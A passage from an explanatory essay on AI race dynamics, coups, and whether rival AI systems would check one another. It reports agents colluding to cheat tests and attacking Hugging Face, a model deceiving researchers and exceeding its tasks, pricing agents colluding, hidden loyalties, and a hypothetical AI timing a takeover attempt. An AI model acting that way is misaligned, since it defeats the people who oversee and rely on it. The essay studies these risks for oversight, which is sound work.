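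A delay can still matter to a close rival. In the six-month example, a six-month delay erases the leader's advantage. But it does not help a country that is years behind. Hendrycks and Khoja think such a country, perhaps Russia, might prefer open war if it lost hope of sabotaging the leaders or stealing their models.

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that a state threatened with sabotage has little reason to stop. It loses its AI programme if it obeys, and the worst sabotage can do if it refuses is destroy that programme. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state that refused would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and would reveal its intentions. Both effects help the state making the threat, but they also bring the two sides closer to war. The threat would have to extend beyond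 AI projects to make refusal clearly worse than obedience, and Abecassis thinks a threat that broad would be much more likely to get out of control.

Michael Mazarr continued the criticism alone in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, which argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Each would study the other's research with near paranoia, which could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja say the critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. They are partly right, since states would spy on and sabotage each other even without a doctrine. But an official doctrine could make an attack easier to justify when the evidence was poor.

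### Threats or reassurance

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, keep up in AI, and make their data centres harder to destroy by hiding, dispersing and protecting them. Frelinger and Mueller, writing for RAND in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), propose a similar strategy. They would make the AI industry and the armed forces resilient enough to survive whatever happens, rather than try to win the race or slow it down.

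These plans conflict with MAIM in practice, because MAIM requires each side's projects to stay visible and vulnerable, while Mazarr wants them hidden and protected. Protection makes a successful first strike less likely, but hidden data centres are much harder to inspect under a later agreement.

Reassurance also has to convince a frightened enemy. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that the United States could choose not to threaten its adversaries' existence even if it had AI powerful enough to crush them, and that making them somewhat more confident of this might be enough to prevent war. Hendrycks and Khoja think American promises would not reassure Russia. Such promises are weak protection against a possibly permanent advantage, because the next president could withdraw them.

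Mazarr is optimistic mainly because he expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, unevenly across fields, so that no single moment gives one country total control. The historical record mostly supports this, but if progress is fast, the leading country could still go through all those steps in a few months.

### War games and models

In June 2026, RAND published a mathematical study of this rivalry, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026). It starts with a Prisoner's Dilemma between the United States and China. In this game, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would do better if they cooperated than if they betrayed each other. The payoffs below are invented for illustration, with the American payoff first.

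| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| United States cooperates | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| United States sabotages | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The United States and China each gain a point by sabotaging, whatever the other does, so both end up with 2 points instead of 3. Root finds that "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or the option of a first strike make the incentives worse. But adding shared dangers, such as loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation.

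To see why, suppose that sabotage by either side takes 2 points from both, because rushed and secretive projects are more likely to end in disaster. Sabotaging a cooperative rival now earns 2 points instead of 4, so cooperating, which earns 3, is better. But a side that expects sabotage still does better by sabotaging too (0 instead of −1). Shared danger makes cooperation possible in this game, but each side still needs a good reason to believe the other will cooperate.

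*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise in which participants advised the US president during such a crisis. They first learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to build human-level AI within a year, and then that an American company claimed to have built it already and was asking for government support. Participants who believed that the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing normal government procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China.

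In another tabletop game, Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and technology companies. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reports that governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying its most powerful AI. Companies often stressed safety to governments while prioritizing it less internally.

How often players attack in these exercises is weak evidence of how likely a real attack is, because players risk nothing and the designers decide how powerful the AI is. The split among participants in the RAND exercise is more informative. They had the same facts but gave different advice, largely because they disagreed about how much being first would matter. Real officials would have the same disagreement, and probably less time to settle it. CNAS wants the US government to run an exercise on when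 and how it might intervene to stop China from building human-level AI.

### Coups with fewer people

Even a dictator needs soldiers to follow orders and civil servants to run the state, and any of them can refuse. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 analysis by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how AI workers could remove this check. Suppose that a coup needs 20 officials to cooperate, and that each independently has a 90% chance of doing so. The chance that all of them do is:

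0.9^20 ≈ 12%

If AI systems replace 15 of the officials, the chance rises to 0.9^5, or about 59%. (In a real coup, people often wait to see who is winning, so their decisions aren't independent.)

The analysis names three risk factors:

- **Loyalty to one leader.** A head of state could replace officials with AI systems that obey only the head of state.
- **Secret loyalties.** Someone at an AI company could train a model to serve them in secret. Every copy would have the same hidden loyalty, including any that the army bought.
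- **Exclusive access.** A few people could keep the most dangerous abilities to themselves. This matters more as progress speeds up, because six months alone with a new system could again be worth five years.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think that leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to attempt a coup, and that one could happen even in an established democracy. They assume AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. This is beyond general human level, although systems with uneven abilities might reach it early in some of these fields.

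Human-level systems could do much of a ministry's paperwork or monitor millions of people's messages, but they couldn't hold a parliament building without robots or armed supporters. So someone plotting to seize power could probably do without civil servants and analysts much sooner than without soldiers. This would make soldiers' willingness to refuse orders especially important during the human-level stage.

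### Wide access, courts and divided control

A plotter's advantage shrinks if other people have similar AI. Chan and colleagues expect the spread of technology to help preserve checks on power, and suggest giving legislatures, courts and civil society tools to detect and challenge abuse. Opposition lawyers with a thousand automated investigators might uncover a plot that a small office would miss. Open models, which trail the best closed ones by about four months, would help, but that delay might be too long if the plotters were moving ten times faster than before.

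Courts can forbid an illegal order, but someone has to enforce the ruling. If AI systems do the work of the police and the civil service, the ruling will be enforced only if those systems obey the law rather than the person in charge. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest requiring government AI to follow the law. This could restore some of the protection that officials with a conscience provide now, but only if inspectors can find secret loyalties in the systems and a hostile leader cannot retrain the systems.

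Divided control is a stronger safeguard because it doesn't depend on the AI's character. A company could require several people from different departments to approve any change to its most capable model, and a government could buy from competing suppliers. But rivalry between states makes control harder to divide, because a government that fears foreign theft will want fewer sites, fewer staff and more secrecy. Those conditions would also help someone plotting to seize power.

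### Watching and slowing automated research

Chan and colleagues propose that companies report what share of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms improve and how they supervise internal systems. They also suggest placing independent auditors inside some companies, much as American nuclear regulators keep inspectors at power plants. These auditors could notice when a few executives had exclusive use of a new system. They would also give governments better evidence than companies choose to publish. Anthropic, for example, redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

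Reporting might not calm a foreign rival. If a public report showed that an American company had fully automated its research, officials in Beijing would learn that it had crossed the line Hendrycks and his co-authors propose. Publishing such reports is safer if the company has also agreed to limits.

A limit on the pace of progress would directly reduce the value of a lead. The table shows the six-month example under several policies. "Limited" means no more than twice the old pace.

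| Policy | Gap when the rival automates its research, in progress at the old pace | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 5 years | The gap stays the same |
| Both developers limited | 1 year | The gap stays the same |
| Only the leader limited | 1 year | The rival overtakes within about six weeks |
| No limits, but chip controls put the rival a year behind | 10 years | The gap stays the same |

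Limiting only one country's developers would therefore quickly let the other country take the lead. Chan and colleagues warn that a limit could also concentrate power within a country, because the government could use it to hold back every company except one it favours.

An agreement to limit both would need verification. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest tracking where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres. Abecassis would set limits at an earlier stage, on making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in one place, because outsiders can see factories and buildings more easily than automated research. That seems the better place to start, though better software would weaken this limit, as it would any control on chips. Some analysts reject the whole approach, including Dodge and Hochberg (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. According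 to CNAS, the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, which is still far short of agreeing to inspections.

The United States has meanwhile tightened its chip controls. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). According to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to such computing power entirely. The rule could make it harder for China to run millions of automated researchers and give the United States something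 to offer in negotiations. But as the last row of the table shows, it could also greatly increase the lead that China fears.

Britain has proposed a "Manchester Compact" for its G20 presidency in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, 2026). Disclosure and independent checks would make secret acceleration and hidden loyalties harder to maintain. The G20 is a sensible forum because the United States, China and Russia all belong to it. But the list of subjects doesn't include a limit on the pace of research, and the countries most afraid of each other haven't yet agreed to any of the compact.

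### Restraint without an agreement

Companies sometimes hold back on their own. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, people expected the model to be much better at working without human help, but in internal tests it tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

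OpenAI's cancelled release is evidence that a leading company will give up a product for safety reasons in the middle of a race. OpenAI lost little, though, because it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Cancelling a release also doesn't by itself slow automated research, since a company can keep using the model internally.

Anthropic has set a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which it meets if it either observes or expects a large enough speed-up. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Counting expectations is sensible, because a company that waited for proof might get it only after its lead had begun to grow. But Anthropic both wrote the threshold and judged when it had met it, so rivals have little reason to rely on it as a limit.

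The company also has a strong reason to keep going. Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments and have limited time to secure their position. If Anthropic's managers believe this, they would think it dangerous to pause and let a Chinese developer catch up, even if their own models gave them reasons to stop.

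## Whether many AI systems would check one another

Competition makes it hard for any developer to slow down, but it also means that no developer's systems would be the only capable ones. Some people hope this would keep AI systems in check. If many systems of similar ability serve different people, none can overpower the rest, and each can help its owner catch the others misbehaving. A bank's AI might notice that a supplier's AI had falsified its accounts, for example, or one company's model might find sabotage in code that another's had written. The hope depends on four conditions:

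- The systems have different aims, so they gain little by covering for one another.
- Their errors are independent enough for some systems to notice what others miss.
- Their abilities and resources are comparable, so the rest can stop any one of them.
- Each has an owner who can correct it and wants to do so.

If these conditions fail badly enough, Karnofsky's comparison of all AI systems with all humans becomes the relevant one.

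A million copies of one model are poorly suited to checking one another, because they share any blind spots and unwanted aims that training gave them. Their assigned aims can still differ, as when one copy bargains for a buyer and another for a seller. A thousand separately trained models would be much more promising, but the world is unlikely to have that many at the highest level of capability because only a few companies can afford to train them.

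### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more accurate models were more alike, using another measure of similarity. Some of this agreement may come from faulty answer keys, which would mark two good models wrong for giving the same correct answer.

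Shared mistakes make a group of checkers less useful than its size suggests. If n is the number of checkers and ρ (rho) is the average correlation between their errors, a standard formula gives:

equivalent number of independent checkers = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families (groups of related models) 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between models was 0.39, so the nine were worth about two independent models. *SynthAVE* (2026) reported a similar result when 21 combinations of models and instructions were used to judge product data for online shops. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered 568 forecasting questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. For human forecasters, the correlation is usually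 between 0.1 and 0.3.

| Checkers | Average correlation of errors | Equivalent number of independent checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 combinations of models and instructions | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Three companies' models making forecasts | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| A thousand different models | 0.39 (assumed) | 2.6 |
| A thousand human forecasters | 0.2 (assumed) | 5.0 |
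| A million copies that always make the same mistakes | 1 | 1 |

A thousand different models would therefore be hardly better than nine if their errors stayed as similar as they were in Kohli's test.

This formula applies to averaging opinions, but exposing misconduct may take only one system that reports it. Kohli's figures are more encouraging here. The average model was wrong on about 325 of the 1,000 questions, but all nine gave the same wrong answer on only about 29. A person who settled every disagreement correctly would have fixed more than 90% of a typical model's mistakes, but would have had to settle 681 questions. Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people also disagree, so ordinary work might cause fewer disputes. Even so, people couldn't review anything like that share of the output of millions of automated workers.

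Choosing a checker from another company helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of open-weight models judge whether claims were true. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, then:

share of false claims that both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are unrelated, both would accept the same false claim 4% of the time. With a correlation of 0.36, the average that Gorbett and colleagues found within model families by one method, this would rise to 9.8%. With 0.26, the average across families, it would be 8.2%. Halving each model's error rate would help much more than mixing families, reducing the share to 4.2% even at the higher correlation. In the actual data, mixing families reduced shared mistakes from 9.8% to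 8.9% by that method and raised them from 8.4% to 8.9% by another.

Organizations that use similar models can also all turn down the same people. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 firms each picked a language model at random to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms' rankings had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 0.3%.

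These studies measure ordinary mistakes, so they don't show that models share aims. But a checker that accidentally misses the same sabotage as another checker gives no more protection than one that deliberately ignores it.

### Comparable ability

Chan and colleagues write that existing checks on power work only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others. The same limit applies to AI systems that check each other's work. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models. The grader underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was mistaken. A group of weaker models might therefore raise false alarms about a stronger one and miss its real misconduct.

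Checking work can be easier than producing it, so a checker doesn't always have to be as capable as the system it checks. A weaker model can run a program and see whether it crashes, but it would have more trouble deciding whether an unfamiliar training method would give the next model a hidden loyalty. If progress sped up, a developer with a lead of a few months could soon have systems so capable that its rivals' systems couldn't assess their most important work.

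### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

AI systems can cause harm together even if each does what its owner wants. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describe three ways this can happen:

- **Miscoordination:** systems with the same goal fail to work together, as when two rescue drones each leave the same valley for the other to search.
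- **Conflict:** systems with different goals fail to cooperate even though they could all do better by cooperating, as when fishing fleets empty a lake.
- **Collusion:** systems cooperate where people want them to compete.

A stable balance needs AI systems that can settle disputes with each other but won't collude against the public. Hammond and colleagues also warn that errors tolerable in one system can compound when many systems react to each other.

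Financial markets had a failure of this kind on 6 May 2010, when an automated program began selling about $4.1 billion of contracts tied to American share prices. Other firms' programs bought the contracts and quickly sold them on, often to each other, and prices fell faster. At its lowest point that afternoon, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%. The programs had different owners who were competing for profit, but competition didn't stop them from making the fall worse. The exchange's automatic safeguard, which applied to all of them, helped by pausing trading in the contracts for five seconds, after which prices began to recover.

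### Collusion on prices

Pricing experiments test whether AI systems with different owners would compete. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents built on the DeepSeek-R1 model repeatedly set prices for competing products. Nobody told them to cooperate. An agent could gain customers by undercutting its rivals, but a price war would leave all of them worse off. "Patient" agents had instructions to maximise profit over a long period.

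| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one that cares only about immediate profit | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal market data | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Collusion weakened when sellers had different goals and information, and when a fourth or fifth seller was added. It did not weaken when the models differed in size, and the smaller model followed the high price set by the larger one. The number of sellers may matter a great deal for advanced AI, since a market with two or three leading developers would fall in the range where collusion was strongest.

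*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested markets with four sellers, each using a small, cheap model from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or DeepSeek. The sellers couldn't communicate. Lee tested eleven combinations of models, with 20 runs of 200 rounds for each, and scored the results on a scale where 0 is the profit expected under competition and 1 is the profit of a monopoly. Markets where all four sellers used the same model averaged 0.40 and mixed markets averaged 0.31, a difference small enough to be chance. The market with all four companies' models scored only 0.02.

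The low score with all four models may have more to do with the erratic OpenAI model than with diversity. Markets that included it rarely settled on stable prices, whatever the other sellers used. Without those markets, single-model markets averaged 0.58 and mixed ones 0.66. The Google and Anthropic models together scored 0.92, higher than either did alone. The models tested were also among the weakest their makers sold, so stronger ones might behave differently.

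The owners' incentives are another problem. A shop makes more money when its AI keeps prices high, so the owner, who is best placed to correct the system, has a reason not to. Keppo and colleagues found that agents responded to instructions to avoid collusion, but Lee cites another experiment in which a written ban failed and outside enforcement worked, so instructions may not be enough. We can rely on rival owners to expose each other's AI systems only when they would gain by it, and customers or citizens may need a regulator to act for them.

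### Sharing a fishery

AI systems also have trouble cooperating when people would want them to. GovSim, a test introduced in 2024, puts several agents in charge of a shared resource such as a fishery. In one version, which *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes, a lake holds up to 100 units of fish. After each round's catch, the remaining fish double in number, up to that limit. The fishery collapses if the stock falls below 5 units, and the game lasts at most 12 rounds.

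Five agents can each take 10 units every round forever, because the remaining 50 double back to 100. If each takes 11, the stock at the start of each round goes from 100 to 90, then 70, then 30, and the fourth catch empties the lake. The agents catch 195 units in total, compared with 600 over 12 rounds at the sustainable rate.

According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), only a small fraction of the models in the original study sustained the shared resource, and most failures happened because the models didn't work out the long-term consequences of their actions. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites later experiments in which stronger reasoning didn't reliably lead to cooperation. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents could write and vote on binding rules for their fishery. They proposed rules that would have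 saved the group, including some that removed members, but voted those rules down.

Many of these teams were made up entirely of copies of one model. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, used a single model for each team to keep ability equal. Identical systems therefore don't necessarily act as one. This makes a conspiracy among AI systems somewhat less worrying, but agents that can't share a fishery may also struggle to avoid an arms race or a market crash.

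### Would rival systems fight?

Some people expect AI systems with different goals to be enemies. Suppose one system's goal is to turn all available matter into paperclips and another's is to make pencils. Neither can fully succeed while the other survives, and an updated version of either system with slightly different goals threatens the version it replaces. On this view, the systems would eventually fight over chips, power plants and territory, and people would be casualties even if no system deliberately attacked them.

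Whether such a system would attack early depends on how fast the number of rivals grows. Suppose it has a 1% chance of defeating humanity now, and the chance doubles each year until it reaches 100%. If it defeats humanity, it must then fight all the other hostile systems, each equally likely to win. Its overall chance of winning is its chance of defeating humanity divided by the number of hostile systems, including itself.

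| Years it waits | Chance of defeating humanity | Overall chance if the number of hostile systems grows by half each year | Overall chance if the number triples each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 4% | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 16% | 3.2% | 0.2% |
| 7 | 100% | 5.9% | 0.05% |
| 9 | 100% | 2.6% | 0.005% |

If rivals multiply slowly, the system does best to hide for seven years before acting, but if they multiply quickly, it does best to act immediately, even though it will almost certainly fail. In the second case, weak systems would make many failed attempts, which would give society plenty of warning before a strong one succeeded.

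If ten independent attempts each had a 1% chance of success, there would be about a 90% chance that all of them failed. But if people did nothing in response, the chance of at least one success would reach about 50% after 69 attempts. Failed attempts are useful as warnings only if people learn from them. The systems whose power grows fastest have the best reason to wait, so the most dangerous ones might give no warning.

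The argument assumes single-minded systems that can never accept a compromise. Systems with more moderate aims might divide resources, as states usually do. They could also form an alliance against people, though each member would be tempted to win human trust by informing on the others. Members would need ways to verify one another's intentions, and people could probably use the same methods to inspect them. That makes a lasting secret alliance between different companies' systems harder, but copies of one model might predict each other well enough to cooperate without such methods.

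### 1,200 agents that should have worked alone

The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is the clearest real case of unwanted cooperation between agents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI examining it for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents contacted one another instead of taking their security tests separately, and about 700 of them went on to take part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of one unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model.

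The agents had different tasks, but many of the tasks were impossible, so those agents shared an interest in cheating. An AI-assisted analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack found that 97 wanted information about the scoring and 21 expressed a wish to help their "peers" or the group. Across the wider incident, agents often shared discoveries that did not improve their own scores, and some risked failing their own tests to help the "collective".

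Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment. One refused to take part. Another blocked a plan to deceive a person, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. But the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting people, and none that tried.

The investigators found very little reasoning about how to avoid detection by people, and the agents were mainly trying to pass a test, not to seize power. One researcher suggested that the agents might have been willing to follow each other's requests because they were trained to collaborate. If so, training automated researchers to work well together could also make them less likely to report each other. The incident is good evidence about copies of one model, but it provides little evidence about how systems from rival companies would behave.

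The investigation itself showed how hard it can be to find an independent checker. The three investigators had too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyze it. They said they couldn't rule out deliberate deception in its analysis.

Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one. OpenAI let outsiders examine it within weeks, which is a good start. But the investigation didn't cover whether the company's planned fixes would work, so it can't show that people have learned enough to prevent a more serious attempt.

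### Telling balance from collusion

If AI systems rarely report each other, they may all be behaving well, or they may be missing or hiding the same offences. Researchers could find out which by planting known violations. Suppose three systems each catch 70% of them. If their failures are unrelated, only 2.7% of the violations will go undetected by all three, but if they have the same blind spots, 30% will. The test should compare copies of one model, different models from one company and models from rival companies.

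The same test could show whether a system fails to report fraud because it is unable to or because it is unwilling. Researchers would show the system identical evidence of fraud, attributing the fraud to a person in some cases and to a copy of the system in others. If the system reported the person much more often than the copy, it would be protecting copies of itself. The test should also include cases where the system gains by staying silent, since real systems might benefit from a rival's misconduct.

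Gorbett and colleagues offer a way to check for shared mistakes without an answer key. They give two models a pair of opposite claims, such as that one number is larger than another and that it is smaller. If both models accept both claims, they have certainly made the same mistake. The method can't detect when both models confidently accept the false claim and reject the true one, so a good result wouldn't prove that their errors were independent.

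In markets, a regulator could replace one AI seller with a very different program and watch the price. If the price fell while costs stayed the same, the earlier price was probably not competitive. When Keppo and colleagues paired a language-model agent with a simpler trial-and-error program, prices were 2% to 8% above the competitive level, compared with 22% for two language-model agents. The sellers' own explanations would be a poor substitute for this test. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) found that, of nine models, even the one whose stated reasoning best matched the structure of its decisions kept prices above the competitive level.

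Records of real incidents would be the most direct evidence. They should show who raised the first alarm, whether another company's AI had seen the problem earlier, and what the offending system's owner did about it. If AI systems were checking one another, rival systems would often report misconduct before people noticed it, and owners would correct the offending system even when its behaviour was profitable.
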